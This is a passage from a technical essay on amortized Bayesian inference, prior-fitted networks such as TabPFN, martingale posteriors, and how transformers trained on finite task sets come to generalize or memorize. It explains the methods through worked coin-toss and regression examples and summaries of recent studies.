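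| Transformer, reverse KL | 28.7 | 102.3 |
| GRU, reverse KL | 60.2 | 106.0 |
| DeepSets, reverse KL | 62.8 | 125.9 |
| Optimization per dataset | 25.1 | 104.0 |
| HMC per dataset | 18.7 | 98.1 |

The transformer trained with reverse KL comes close to the separately run methods. Replacing its Gaussian with a normalizing flow changed little, with errors of 29.4 and 102.6. The forward KL result for non-linear regression is poor because the posterior has many peaks, and Mittal and colleagues suggest the network averages over them.

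These errors measure the quality of the posterior imperfectly. Mittal and colleagues computed the error of each parameter draw and then averaged the errors, whereas the posterior predictive distribution averages the forecasts first. Spread among the draws worsens their measure, so a single good parameter value can score better than the exact posterior. In linear classification with 100 features, for example, optimization reached 70.3% accuracy and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo reached 62.1%.

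Direct comparisons with the posterior gave more mixed results. For the mean of a two-dimensional Gaussian, networks trained with reverse KL had symmetric KL divergences (which count both directions) of 0.017 to 0.035 from the exact posterior, compared with 44 for the prior. For linear regression with 100 features, one of these networks still had a divergence of 104.5, compared with 187 for the prior. In the Gaussian mixture test, the transformer trained using forward KL with a flow was closer to MCMC samples, with a squared Wasserstein distance of 1.20 compared with 3.00 for reverse KL, because it covered both ways of labelling the components.

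### Spending computation on one dataset

If a particular dataset matters enough, *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) recommends starting from the network's answer and optimizing the approximation further for that dataset. In the Gaussian example, this would move the means from 0.75 to 1, but the 0.144 nats from the missing correlation would remain. On real tabular data, Mittal and colleagues found that optimizing the parameters converged much faster when it started from the network's output than from a draw from the prior.

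Many scientific simulators have no likelihood formula to optimize. *Neural Estimation of Summary Statistics for Simulation-Based Inference with Non-Asymptotic Guarantees* (2026) therefore refines the answer with a form of MCMC that simulates a dataset for each proposed parameter value and favours values whose summaries are close to the observed summary. The network's summary stays fixed, so this refinement can't recover information the summary has lost.

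Importance weighting keeps the network's draws but weights each in proportion to its prior density times its likelihood, divided by the density the network gave it. As the number of draws grows, the weighted averages converge to the exact posterior averages, provided the network's distribution covers the whole posterior. The effective sample size estimates how many draws from the exact posterior would be as accurate as the weighted ones.

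In the Gaussian example, the approximation with means of 0.75 and variances of 1/2 is too narrow for this. The exact posterior extends much further in the direction where one quantity rises and the other falls, so a few rare draws far out in that direction get very large weights, and the variance of the weights is infinite. Widening the approximation's variances to 1 makes the variance of the weights finite, and 1,000 draws are then worth about 690 exact ones.

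Harder problems leave far fewer effective samples. In a five-dimensional test in *Amortised adaptive importance sampling* (2026), a shared sampler had an effective sample size of 3.6% of its draws, compared with 0.2% to 1.2% for methods that adapted to each problem separately. The shared sampler's estimate of the mean had an average error of 1.68, compared with 2.58 for the best of the separate methods and 0.09 for exact samples. Importance weighting also needs a likelihood, which the priors behind TabPFN and TabICLv2 don't provide.

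### Retraining near the observed data

Another fix is to train the network mainly on simulations that resemble the observed dataset, since broad priors can waste much of the training effort. *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators* (Kelly, Frazier and colleagues, 2026) cites a model of a brain cell for which 99.98% of simulations from the prior had undefined features.

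The method weights each simulation by how close its summary s is to the observed summary. The weighting doesn't change the correct posterior as long as the weight depends only on s. For the coin, suppose we keep only simulations with 3 to 7 heads in 32 tosses. Among those with exactly 5 heads, the biases still follow Beta(6, 28). If we instead kept only simulations with a bias between 0.1 and 0.25, the network would learn a different posterior.

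Kelly and colleagues define the amortization gap at the observed dataset as the network's expected log loss there minus the lowest loss that any setting of its weights could achieve. If d is the distance between a simulated summary and the observed one, and w is the simulation's weight, they prove that the gap is at most

4C₁ E[w d] + 2C₂ √E[w d²] + 2C₃ E[w d^κ],

where κ is greater than 1. The constants depend on how smoothly the network's output and the exact posterior change with the data. All three terms shrink when the weights favour nearby simulations. If the method discards everything beyond a small distance ε, the bound is proportional to ε.

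The bound assumes that training reaches the minimum of the expected weighted loss, so it doesn't account for the added error from having fewer simulations. If only 1% of 100,000 simulations are close enough, the network has 1,000 to learn from. The bound's constants are unknown in practice, and Kelly and colleagues describe it as a guideline for choosing simulations. The bound is not useful when the observed summary lies outside the range the simulator can produce. A network retrained this way is reliable only near one dataset, so the next dataset may need its own training run.

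### One network for several questions

One network can also be used for several inference tasks. *OneFlowSBI* (Nautival, Ju and colleagues, 2026) trains a single network on a simulator's parameters and observations together. An extra input marks each number as known, to be sampled, or absent, so the same network can sample the posterior, the likelihood or a forecast from incomplete data.

To measure how much accuracy is lost by sharing one network, the shared network was compared with four specialist networks of the same design, each trained for a single question. The test used a model of predator and prey populations with four unknown rates and 20 observed counts, and every network was trained on 30,000 simulations. The shared network's posterior, the distribution of the rates given the counts, was close to the specialist's. Most of the lost accuracy was in the likelihood, the distribution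 of the counts given the rates, which received 20% of the shared network's training examples and all of its specialist's. Leaving out training on partly known data improved both the posterior and the likelihood, but left the shared network untrained for questions of that kind.

This gap is measured relative to the posterior specialist, another trained network, which had a classifier score of 0.697 against reference samples, where 0.5 is ideal. A shared network that matched the specialist perfectly would therefore still be noticeably wrong.

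*CogFormer* (2026) uses one network for whole families of statistical models. The shared network's parameter errors stayed within about 15% of those of a network trained for a single model. The two networks produced very similar posteriors for individual parameters, but their joint posteriors differed detectably. More simulations reduced the difference.

### When the shared network wins

By definition, a shared network can't beat the best separately fitted approximation of the same form on the objective that defines "best". It can beat a separate fit that uses a simpler form, stops too early or optimizes a different objective. In the Gaussian example, a shared network that allowed correlations and had a total error of 0.05 nats relative to the exact posterior would beat the best factorized Gaussian on that dataset, which has an error of 0.144 nats.

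In Mittal and colleagues' test of non-linear regression with 50 features, a transformer trained for varying numbers of features had a squared error of 278.3, compared with 303.9 for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) and 309.2 for optimization. HMC converges to the exact posterior if it runs long enough, so either the HMC runs were too short or the transformer scored better on this measure because it understated its uncertainty.

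Luo also compares several methods with the exact posterior over which variables matter in a regression, computed by enumeration. The shared network's average error in each variable's probability was 0.047 after 25,000 training steps and 0.037 after 100,000, and a larger network reached 0.028. Across the same three cases, the excess log loss of the predictions fell from 0.036 to 0.024 to 0.016, and this remaining loss could be measured only against the exact posterior. Two methods run separately on each dataset, one based on decision trees and the other on Gaussian processes, were much further from the exact posterior.

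## Consistency tests that need no reference answer

When no exact posterior is available, we can still use the forecaster alone to check whether its predictions fit together as Bayes' rule requires.

### Exchangeability and the martingale property

Multiplying a forecaster's successive predictions gives a probability for every sequence of outcomes. Under the uniform prior, heads followed by tails has probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, and so does tails followed by heads. This sequence is exchangeable, which means that every reordering has the same probability, so the order carries no information.

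A network can ignore the order of its context and still violate exchangeability. Suppose it gives heads a probability of 0.50 at first, 0.66 after one head and 0.35 after one tail. The probability of heads then tails is 0.50 × 0.34 = 0.170, but the probability of tails then heads is 0.50 × 0.35 = 0.175.

By de Finetti's theorem, if a forecaster's predictions make an infinite sequence exchangeable, they are exactly the posterior predictive distribution (PPD) for some prior over latent tasks. Conversely, as Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) explain in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, any Bayesian model that treats observations as independent given the task makes them exchangeable.

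The martingale property is a weaker requirement. It says that a forecast must stay the same on average when the forecaster samples the next outcome from its own forecast and adds it to the context. After 5 heads in 32 tosses, an imagined toss lands heads with probability 6/34 and raises the exact forecast to 7/35. If it lands tails, the forecast falls to 6/35. The average is

6/34 × 7/35 + 28/34 × 6/35 = 6/34.

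A simulated toss contains no new information about the coin, so it can't change the forecast on average. Falck and colleagues give the example of a drug trial with results for 50 of its 100 patients. If simulating the other 50 shifts the expected outcome, no evidence supports that shift.

Now suppose a rule puts 90% of its weight on the exact forecast and 10% on the last toss, which was tails. Its forecast is 0.9 × 0.176 = 0.159. An imagined head raises this to 0.280 and an imagined tail lowers it to 0.154. Weighted by the rule's own forecast, these average 0.174. The rule fails the test because this average is 0.015 higher than its original forecast, even though there is no new data.

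Exchangeability implies the martingale property, but the reverse is not true. A rule that moves its forecast 5% of the way towards each new toss satisfies the martingale property, because the toss equals the forecast on average. But the rule gives recent tosses more weight than old ones, so its forecast depends on their order. The martingale property guarantees only that imagined outcomes become exchangeable far into the future.

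A forecaster that fails the test therefore can't be an exact Bayesian predictor for exchangeable data under any prior, but a forecaster with the wrong prior can still pass. One that always outputs 0.5 passes, for example. A network trained on the uniform prior might also behave exactly as if the prior were Beta(2, 1). It would then pass every test of this kind while outputting 7/35 = 0.200 instead of 0.176.

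### From forecasts to a distribution over the coin

Repeated sampling can turn a next-outcome forecaster into a distribution over the latent task. For the coin, the procedure has four steps:

1. Start with the 32 observed tosses and sample toss 33 from the forecast.
2. Add the sampled toss to the context, compute a new forecast and sample toss 34.
3. Continue for many tosses, then record the final forecast. This continuation is one rollout.
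4. Return to the original 32 tosses and repeat the procedure, perhaps a thousand times.

Each rollout settles near a different value, because early imagined heads make later ones more likely. With the exact predictor and very long rollouts, the recorded values follow the posterior for the coin's bias, Beta(6, 28). *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors* (Nagler and Rügamer, 2025) credits this approach to Fong, Holmes and Walker (2023), who called the resulting distribution the martingale posterior. By a theorem of Doob, this distribution equals the ordinary posterior under the prior implicit in the forecasts.

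Rollouts can distinguish between beliefs that give the same single forecast. Beta(6, 28) and Beta(60, 280) both give heads a probability of 0.176, but the long-run share of heads varies more across rollouts from the first (standard deviation 0.064) than from the second (0.021). Aswadi and colleagues use rollouts to study the prior a network has learned.

The result is only as good as the forecaster, even when the forecaster satisfies the martingale property. Two rules that satisfy it show this. With the rule that always predicts 0.5, all rollouts end at 0.5, as if the coin were certainly fair. With the rule that moves the prediction 5% of the way towards each toss, every rollout eventually becomes an endless run of heads or of tails, as if the coin had two identical sides.

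Rollouts that stop too early also understate the uncertainty. After 100 imagined tosses, the exact predictor's forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.056 instead of 0.064.

The martingale posterior separates epistemic uncertainty, which more data would remove, from aleatoric uncertainty, which is irreducible noise. The variance of the next toss is 0.176 × 0.824 = 0.145. Of this, 0.004 comes from not knowing the bias, and the other 0.141 would remain even if we knew it. In a medical table, the epistemic part determines whether collecting data from more patients would help. *TabCUQ* (2026) points out that a positive estimate of a treatment effect doesn't establish that the effect is positive, since the estimate's sign may depend on which limited data happened to be in the context.

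### How nearly prior-fitted networks pass

PFNs satisfy the martingale property only approximately, and the size of the error is hard to measure. Fortini and colleagues tested two transformers trained on coin flips with the uniform prior, one for 600 steps and one for 50,000. Because a coin flip has only two outcomes, they could calculate the average change in the forecast, or drift, without sampling. The 600-step network's drift was visibly biased.

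The two versions of *A Principled Framework for Uncertainty Decomposition in TabPFN* (2026) use different conditions, both weaker than the martingale property. The first version requires the absolute sizes of the drifts to have a finite sum, while the revised version lets upward and downward drifts cancel. In tests, both networks were consistent with the revised conditions, but neither met the stricter condition that the first version needs for its approximate posterior.

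For TabPFN, the tests of the stricter conditions were inconclusive because sampling noise overwhelmed any drift. Small drifts are also hard to detect in the coin example, where one imagined toss moves the exact forecast by about 0.011. Detecting an average drift of 0.0001 at two standard errors would take about 47,000 sampled tosses, yet a drift of that size in the same direction for 1,000 steps would move the forecast by 0.1. Fortini and colleagues did not test the revised conditions on TabPFN.

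*Concentration and Calibration in Predictive Bayesian Inference* (Frazier and Wang, 2026) shows how much a rollout can drift before no posterior exists. Its forecaster predicts from a normal distribution and updates the mean and variance after each sampled value. Frazier and Wang add a bias c to both at every step t. Each biased sample raises the running mean by about c/t, so a constant bias accumulates without limit and no posterior exists.

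If the bias shrinks as 1/√t, a posterior exists but has the wrong centre. If forecasting starts from 100 observations with variance 1, the mean drifts by about 0.2 in total, or roughly two posterior standard deviations. With a bias of 1/t, it drifts by about 0.01. A forecaster can therefore fail the martingale test and still give a useful posterior if its bias shrinks quickly enough.

### Posteriors from TabPFN and TabICL

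Rollouts are harder for tables because each new row also needs features, which TabPFN doesn't predict. Each pass through the network takes time proportional to at least the square of the number of rows, so a rollout of N rows takes time proportional to at least N³.

*TabMGP* (Ng, Fong and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless uses TabPFN itself for the rollouts. It estimates summaries of a whole population rather than the forecast at one input. For one such summary on wine data, its sets contained the true value 97% of the time, compared with 75% for a bootstrap and 73% for a conventional Bayesian model, and they were also smaller.

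Nagler and Rügamer use the network only once, to get a starting forecast at one input. They then replace the network with a simple formula that shifts the forecast slightly towards each sampled outcome. The formula satisfies the martingale property exactly, and the shifts become smaller as the rollout continues.

In a test on eight real datasets, 90% intervals for the 90th percentile of the outcome had coverage of 79% to 99% with TabPFN and 57% to 90% with a bootstrap, which refits the network to resampled data. The true percentiles were unknown, so a second PFN, fitted to the much larger held-out part of each dataset, supplied the reference. Errors common to both fits would not show up in these figures.

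This method no longer shows what the network would learn from more data. The interval's width depends on the network's forecast, the number of rows and the number of features, so two networks with the same forecast at an input get the same interval, even if one would change its forecast much faster as data arrived.

Fortini and colleagues avoid rollouts and measure how much the forecast moved as the real data came in. They put the rows in random order and run TabPFN on the first row, the first two rows and so on. If Pₖ is the probability of some event after k rows, they approximate the posterior by a normal distribution centred at Pₙ with variance V/n, where

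V = (1/n) Σₖ k²(Pₖ − Pₖ₋₁)².

For the exact coin forecaster, toss k moves the forecast by the difference between the outcome and the previous forecast, divided by k + 2. These moves shrink as k grows, but the factor k² in V cancels most of the shrinkage, so V approaches the variance of a single toss. A V of 0.145 gives a standard deviation of 0.067 after 32 tosses, close to the exact 0.064.

The table gives the coverage of 95% bands for the true probability at single inputs, with the average width in brackets. Each result uses 50 simulated datasets with 10 features.

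| Data and number of rows | Fortini and colleagues | Bootstrap | Nagler and Rügamer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 200 | 97% (0.39) | 93% (0.42) | 98% (0.85) |
| Linear, 1,000 | 100% (0.25) | 91% (0.30) | 100% (0.55) |
| Poisson counts, 200 | 87% (0.07) | 90% (0.13) | 30% (0.10) |
| Poisson counts, 1,000 | 98% (0.10) | 85% (0.10) | 7% (0.00) |

The method based on observed changes does best overall, although its 100% coverage means its bands are wider than necessary. Nagler and Rügamer's proof that their rollouts converge assumes a continuous forecast, which may explain why they fail on counts. Bands meant to cover the truth at many inputs at once are harder to get right. With 200 rows of Poisson counts, Fortini and colleagues' bands achieved this simultaneous coverage only 48% of the time.

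Far from the data, the method can attribute uncertainty to noise when it actually comes from a lack of knowledge. In some classification tests, TabPFN gave all classes equal probability there, whatever the context contained. Because these predictions didn't change with the context, the method attributed nearly all of the uncertainty to noise. It would do the same for a forecaster that always gives a coin a 0.5 probability of heads.

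Running the network on every prefix of the data is also slow. Tan, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *PFN-TS*, use only prefixes of 2, 4, 8 rows and so on, which reduces 1,024 passes to 10. They needed this speed because their method chooses repeatedly between actions with uncertain rewards. It had the best average rank on nonlinear problems. Using fewer prefixes makes the estimate noisier. Ten prefixes give nine changes, and if these are independent and roughly normal, the estimated variance has a standard error of about 47%.

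### Consistent forecasts with poor coverage

A forecaster can satisfy the martingale property and still get its uncertainty wrong. Suppose it estimates a mean from 100 observations and always assumes a noise variance of 1, when the true variance is 4. Its rollouts give the mean a standard deviation of 0.1, but the estimate varies between datasets with a standard deviation of 0.2. A 95% interval from the rollouts therefore contains the true mean only 67% of the time.

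In *Bagged Martingale Posteriors*, Wang, Fong and Frazier (2026) found a similar failure in a regression where the forecaster's model was wrong. The 95% sets covered the true value 78.5% of the time. Their correction needs no additional rollouts. It starts each rollout from a different bootstrap resample of the data, so the results also reflect how much the estimate varies between datasets.

In the example, adding the two variances gives a standard deviation of √(0.01 + 0.04) = 0.224, which raises coverage to 97%. If the assumed noise variance had been right, the same correction would have made the intervals 41% wider than necessary, with 99% coverage.

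If a forecaster converges to the wrong answer, resampling can't correct it. More data narrows the interval around the wrong value, and Frazier and Wang show that coverage can fall arbitrarily close to zero. They propose checking how well the forecaster reproduces real observations before trusting its intervals.

Forecasts at separate inputs also leave out how the errors at those inputs are correlated, which affects the uncertainty of an average treatment effect. *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (Melnychuk, Balazadeh and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same TabPFN forecasts are compatible with very different posteriors over the whole function. If the effect on each of 100 patients is uncertain by 1 unit, the average effect is uncertain by 0.1 units when the errors are independent and by 1 unit when they are perfectly correlated.

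They also find a bias towards assuming that treated and untreated patients are alike, which can persist as the data grow. To correct it, they adjust each posterior draw of the average effect using the errors in the predicted outcomes, with more weight on errors for patients who were unlikely to receive the treatment they got. The adjustment needs draws of whole functions, which they obtain by extending Nagler and Rügamer's rollouts. The corrected uncertainty approaches that of a standard statistical estimator as the data grow.

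### The dispute over uncertainty about the weights

All these methods treat the network's weights as fixed. This matches the view of Fortini and colleagues, who call it a "category error" to use the weights to measure uncertainty about the task. They argue that a PFN already averages over latent tasks in a single pass. They leave out ensembles partly because an ensemble would require retraining the network, which most users can only download.

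Hülskamp and colleagues reply that both kinds of uncertainty affect the forecast. They use the term context error for the loss that even the exact predictor has because the data are limited. For the coin after 32 tosses, this is about 0.021 bits. A network that outputs 0.200 instead of 0.176 adds an amortization error of 0.0026 bits.

Rollouts can't detect that second error if the network behaves exactly as if its prior were Beta(2, 1). Its forecasts are consistent with each other, and its rollouts give a plausible posterior centred at 0.200. A second training run that gave 0.176 instead would reveal the error.

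How much such disagreement between networks matters depends on the amount of data. The three hypothetical coin networks that output 0.174, 0.178 and 0.181 have a standard deviation of 0.0035, about one eighteenth of the uncertainty about the coin, so including it would barely widen an interval. After about 12,000 tosses, however, the uncertainty about the coin would have fallen to 0.0035. If the networks still disagreed as much, ignoring their disagreement would make the interval about 30% too narrow. Hülskamp and colleagues found that contexts longer than those used in training did not reduce how often their networks favoured different classes, so for large tables the uncertainty about the weights may be too large to ignore.

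## Which prior the network has learned

A network whose forecasts pass every consistency test behaves as if it had some prior, but the tests cannot identify which one. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) found conditions under which it is not the training prior, even though the exact forecast under the training prior minimizes the training loss.

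### Two exact predictors for the same data

Raventós and colleagues studied linear regression with eight input features. A task is a vector w of eight weights, and each output is w·x plus normal noise with variance σ² = 0.25. Before training, they drew M weight vectors from a standard normal distribution, and training used only those M vectors. For each training sequence, the program picks one of them at random and generates 16 examples with new inputs and new noise. The network predicts each output from the examples before it. Training minimizes squared error, so the ideal output is again the mean of the PPD.

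The training prior gives each of the M vectors a probability of 1/M. The exact prediction for a new input x is ŵ·x, where

ŵ = Σᵢ aᵢwᵢ, with aᵢ proportional to exp(−Σⱼ(yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ²).

This is an average of the training vectors, weighted by how well each fits the examples so far. If every sequence had a new vector from the normal distribution, the exact estimate would instead be

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy,

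where X holds the inputs and y the outputs. This is ridge regression, a standard method that shrinks the least-squares solution towards zero.

Suppose there is only one feature and the two training tasks are slopes of +1 and −1. The first example has x = 1 and y = 0.4. The weight of +1 is proportional to exp(−0.6²/0.5) = 0.487 and the weight of −1 to exp(−1.4²/0.5) = 0.020. Rescaled to sum to 1, they are 0.96 and 0.04, so the finite prior gives a slope estimate of 0.92. Ridge regression gives 0.4/(1 + 0.25) = 0.32.

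The better estimate depends on the distribution the slope was drawn from. The table shows the expected squared error of the estimated slope after one example at x = 1.

| Source of the test slope | Finite-prior predictor | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| +1 or −1, as in training | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Standard normal distribution | 0.43 | 0.20 |

Training uses only slopes of +1 and −1, so the training loss favours the finite-prior predictor. A network that behaved like ridge regression would have nearly three times as much error as that predictor on the training tasks, but less than half as much on new ones.

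### The task-diversity threshold

The main network in the experiments has eight layers and was trained on 128 million sequences. With up to about 64 training tasks, its error on those tasks closely matched that of the finite-prior predictor, and it did much worse than ridge regression on new tasks. It was therefore close to the exact Bayesian predictor for its training prior. With more training tasks, its predictions moved towards ridge regression. Its error on the training tasks rose above the achievable minimum, while its error on new tasks fell well below that of the finite-prior predictor.

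This shift could reflect too little training on each task. With 64 tasks, each appears in about two million sequences, but with 32,768 tasks, each appears in only about 3,900. Raventós and colleagues therefore kept the tasks fixed and trained on more sequences. With up to 16,384 tasks, the extra training moved the network towards the finite-prior predictor. With 32,768 or more, it moved the network closer to ridge regression. The direction changes at what they call the task-diversity threshold. This threshold was the same whether they used larger batches or trained for longer.

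Above the threshold, the network does not minimize its training loss. The finite-prior predictor would have a lower loss on the same data, but further training brings the network closer to a different predictor. This helps on new tasks, where the network predicts about as well as ridge regression, which is optimal there. The result is consistent with the theory, which identifies the predictor with the lowest loss but doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

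As expected, the gap between the transformer and the exact predictor generally shrank with more training prompts for the regression mixtures in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*. The gap was below 0.01 on 1,000 test prompts.

Raventós and colleagues also tested several simpler explanations, including that the network remembers the training tasks imprecisely. To imitate this, they replaced each training vector in the finite prior with a small normal distribution around it, and chose the width that worked best on new tasks. With 2¹³ or more training tasks, the network still did better than this blurred predictor.

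The network apparently learned the distribution behind its tasks from the finite sample, rather than defaulting to ridge regression whatever the data. When the task weights came from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a normal one, the threshold was again between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks. Above it, more training improved predictions on new Laplace tasks, for which ridge regression is not optimal.

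### Network size, weight decay and dimension

A smaller, four-layer network had a threshold between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks. Training on eight times as much data did not change the threshold, but making the network deeper or wider raised it, which suggests that memorizing more tasks takes more capacity.

The main network is twice as deep and twice as wide as the smaller one, so it has about eight times as many weights in its layers. Its threshold is also about eight times as high. But widening the main network further did not raise its threshold, so capacity can't be the only limit.

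Weight decay, which pulls the network's weights towards zero during training, lowers the threshold but also makes predictions above it less accurate. Raventós and colleagues suggest that ordinary training may implicitly put some similar pressure on the weights.

The number of input features has a surprisingly small effect on the threshold. For a 12-layer network, the threshold was roughly 2¹⁴ tasks with 8 features, 2¹⁵ with 16 and 2¹⁶ with 32, even though the number of vectors needed to cover the space of tasks grows exponentially with the number of features. Because of this exponential growth, the finite-prior predictor for about a million training tasks was further from ridge regression when there were more features, but the network stayed about equally close to ridge regression.

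### From general to specific during training

Below the threshold, a network can behave like ridge regression for a while and then specialize. Panwar and colleagues had observed that error on new tasks can fall and then rise during training. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, studied this in two-layer networks, again with eight features but with a noise variance of 0.125.

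By the end of training, networks trained on up to 128 tasks behaved like the finite-prior predictor, and those trained on 362 or more behaved like ridge regression. Networks trained on 182 and 256 tasks ended up in between. With 16 to 128 tasks, the error on new tasks first fell towards that of ridge regression during training and later rose to that of the finite-prior predictor, a pattern called transient generalization.

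The change also appears on the training tasks. Carroll and colleagues recorded the outputs of all their networks on the same 512 sequences throughout training and calculated the main directions in which those outputs varied. The second most important direction corresponded to the difference between the two exact predictors, although the calculation used neither predictor. The top two directions together explain only 27.5% of the variation, so the networks also changed in many other ways.

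The general stage lasts longer when there are more tasks. In the small network of Raventós and colleagues, the training step at which the network was closest to ridge regression grew as M^0.47, where M is the number of tasks, so quadrupling the tasks roughly doubled the time. This held up to about 1,000 tasks. With more, the network was still getting closer to ridge regression when training ended, even after two million steps.

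Carroll and colleagues explain the two stages as a trade-off between loss and complexity. They borrow a formula from the theory of Bayesian inference over a network's weights. After n training samples, the log posterior probability of the weights near a given solution is approximately

−nℓ − λ ln n,

where ℓ is the solution's average log loss and λ measures its complexity. λ is small when many changes to the weights barely affect the loss.

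Suppose the finite-prior solution has a loss 0.001 lower than the ridge solution but a λ that is higher by 10. After 10,000 samples, the lower loss adds 10 units of log probability, but the higher λ subtracts 92, so the formula favours ridge regression. It starts to favour the finite-prior solution after about 117,000 samples. With more tasks, the difference in loss shrinks and the finite-prior solution becomes more complex. Halving the difference in loss and doubling the difference in λ would raise the number of samples needed to about 527,000.

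The measurements partly support this explanation. The estimated complexity of the memorizing networks rose with the number of tasks, and it passed that of the ridge-like networks at about the point where transient generalization appeared. But it stopped rising once there were more than 32 tasks, which Carroll and colleagues did not expect.

The formula also implies that every network should move away from ridge regression with enough training, but none above the threshold did. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the networks might have had too little capacity or training, or might have lost some of their ability to learn. They also point out that gradient descent is not Bayesian inference over weights, so the formula is only an analogy for training.

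### Predicting when a network will memorize

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, used a similar trade-off to predict a network's outputs. They studied regression, classification and a task in which the network is given the colours of balls drawn from an urn and has to predict the next colour. For each, they defined a memorizing predictor, which is exact for the training tasks, and a generalizing predictor, which is exact for the distribution those tasks came from.

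They model the network's output as a weighted average of the two. The weight of the memorizing predictor is 1/(1 + e^(−η)), with

η = γN^(1−α) ΔL − ΔC.

Here N is the number of training steps and ΔL is the memorizing predictor's advantage in loss on the training tasks. ΔC is its extra complexity, based on the compressed size of each predictor's code and data. The memorizing predictor's data must include every training task, so ΔC grows with the number of tasks. The constants γ and α, and a third that controls the complexity penalty, come from fitting the formula to some of the networks' outputs.

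Early in training, ΔC dominates and the output is close to that of the generalizing predictor. The memorizing predictor takes over when

N = (ΔC / (γΔL))^(1/(1−α)).

If α were 0.5, for example, doubling the ratio of ΔC to ΔL would make the switch take four times as long. The time to memorize can therefore grow faster than the number of tasks. If there are so many tasks that the two predictors give almost the same outputs, ΔL is close to zero and the switch may never happen in practice.

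The formula fit well when Wurgaft and colleagues tested it on 72 combinations of problem and settings, with 11 training runs each, including conditions they had not used for fitting. In regression, it explained an average of 97% of the variation in the networks' outputs. Its complexity penalty falls as width increases, which accounts for the finding that wider networks memorize more.

The comparisons use only sequences from the training tasks, so they don't test the formula's predictions for sequences from new tasks. In three classification settings, the complexity measure also failed to explain why networks memorized so readily, and Wurgaft and colleagues corrected it by multiplying the size of the generalizing predictor's code by five.

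They also dispute what happens above the threshold. Raventós and colleagues found that more training brings the network closer to ridge regression there. Wurgaft and colleagues found that it also brings the network closer to the memorizing predictor, and does so faster. For example, a network's distance from ridge regression might fall from 0.10 to 0.08 while its distance from the memorizing predictor falls from 0.20 to 0.12. The network would then be closer to both predictors, but its position relative to them would have shifted towards the memorizing one.

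Wurgaft and colleagues call this a refutation and expect all these networks to memorize eventually. Their measurements show that distance from ridge regression alone gives an incomplete picture, but their prediction of eventual memorization extrapolates beyond 100,000 training steps. In some of their runs with a constant learning rate, the relative movement towards memorization levelled off before it was complete. Lowering the learning rate during training sometimes prevented this plateau, but the effect was sensitive to small changes in the training schedule.

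### Is the network Bayesian?

Raventós and colleagues call the behaviour above the threshold non-Bayesian because it departs from the exact forecast for the training prior. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that ridge regression is also an exact Bayesian answer, for a normal prior. Both descriptions are accurate. The network's forecasts are worse than they could be if the M tasks are the only ones that will occur, but when the tasks are a sample from a larger population, as in these experiments, the network predicts new tasks better than the exact Bayesian predictor for its training prior.

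The usual practice of generating a new task for every training sequence supports the broader reading. A network trained on 128 million sequences, each with its own regression vector, has still been trained on only a finite set of vectors, yet nobody would count its failure to memorize them all as an error. The experiment by Raventós and colleagues is unusual because every vector appears thousands of times, so the data contain strong evidence that the set is finite.

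Wurgaft and colleagues describe training itself as approximately Bayesian, with a preference for simple predictors. The accuracy of their formula is evidence for the trade-off, but the formula departs from Bayes' rule. Under Bayes' rule, evidence from independent sequences accumulates in proportion to N, while in the formula it accumulates more slowly, as N^(1−α). Without this change, the formula predicts memorization much too early. Wurgaft and colleagues accept the slower learning as a constraint on the network, so they are describing a Bayesian learner that uses data inefficiently.

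The formula also keeps the weights of the two predictors fixed as the network processes its context. In the one-feature example, equal weights would give an estimate of 0.62, halfway between 0.92 and 0.32. A Bayesian predictor that started with equal weights on the two priors would update those weights using the context. An output of 0.4 is more probable under the normal prior, so that prior's weight would rise to 0.62 and the estimate would be 0.55. A network that matches the formula during the transition is therefore not computing the exact Bayesian prediction for a mixture of the two priors.

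Generalization beyond the training tasks doesn't by itself show that a network has learned a broader prior. In 2024 experiments with finite sets of functions, Müller and colleagues trained a network on sine waves and straight lines, but never on a combination of the two. When the context came from a gently sloping sine wave, the network predicted a sloping wave. The exact mean forecast for the training prior has the same shape, because it is a weighted average of lines and waves, so the network could make this prediction without having learned a new family of functions.

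However, the exact forecast can't reproduce every combination of the training functions. If every function in the prior has a single step up or down, the average of two of them could perfectly match a function that steps up and then down again. But each of the two fits part of the data badly, so the posterior gives them little weight, and the exact forecast is much flatter than the two-step function. A network that predicted the two-step function accurately would have departed from its training prior. The network that Müller and colleagues trained also gave the flatter forecast.

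These comparisons show why researchers need to calculate the exact prediction under the training prior first. Raventós and colleagues did this and found that their networks' predictions differed from it. That difference is much stronger evidence of a broader prior than good performance on new tasks would be.

The departures can also come from the architecture. The eight best sine-and-line networks all predicted larger waves than the exact forecast, and the error grew with the slope. Müller and colleagues attribute this shared error to the architecture. They leave open which priors networks tend to approximate, and note that samples from a prior are typically not enough to identify it.

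### Why equal predictions can hide different posteriors

Raventós et al. and Carroll et al. identified the learned prior by comparing point predictions. This method can't distinguish between priors that lead to the same posterior mean.

In the two-coefficient example from Aswadi and colleagues, the single observation has input (1, 1) and output 1. Under a normal prior, the posterior has a single peak at its mean, (0.5, 0.5). A spike-and-slab prior gives each coefficient a substantial chance of being almost exactly zero, so the likely coefficient pairs include ones near (1, 0) and (0, 1), but the posterior mean is the same. For a new input of (1, −1), both priors give a mean prediction of 0. The most likely outputs are near 0 under the normal prior but near 1 and −1 under the spike-and-slab prior.

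Comparing full forecasts would separate the two priors here, but it isn't always enough. The forecast for the next coin flip or the next ball from an urn depends only on the posterior mean, so two priors with the same posterior mean give the same forecast. By de Finetti's theorem, a consistent forecaster's predictions in every possible context determine its prior. The ambiguity arises because an experiment covers only some contexts, and often measures only mean predictions.

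### Recovering the prior from rollouts

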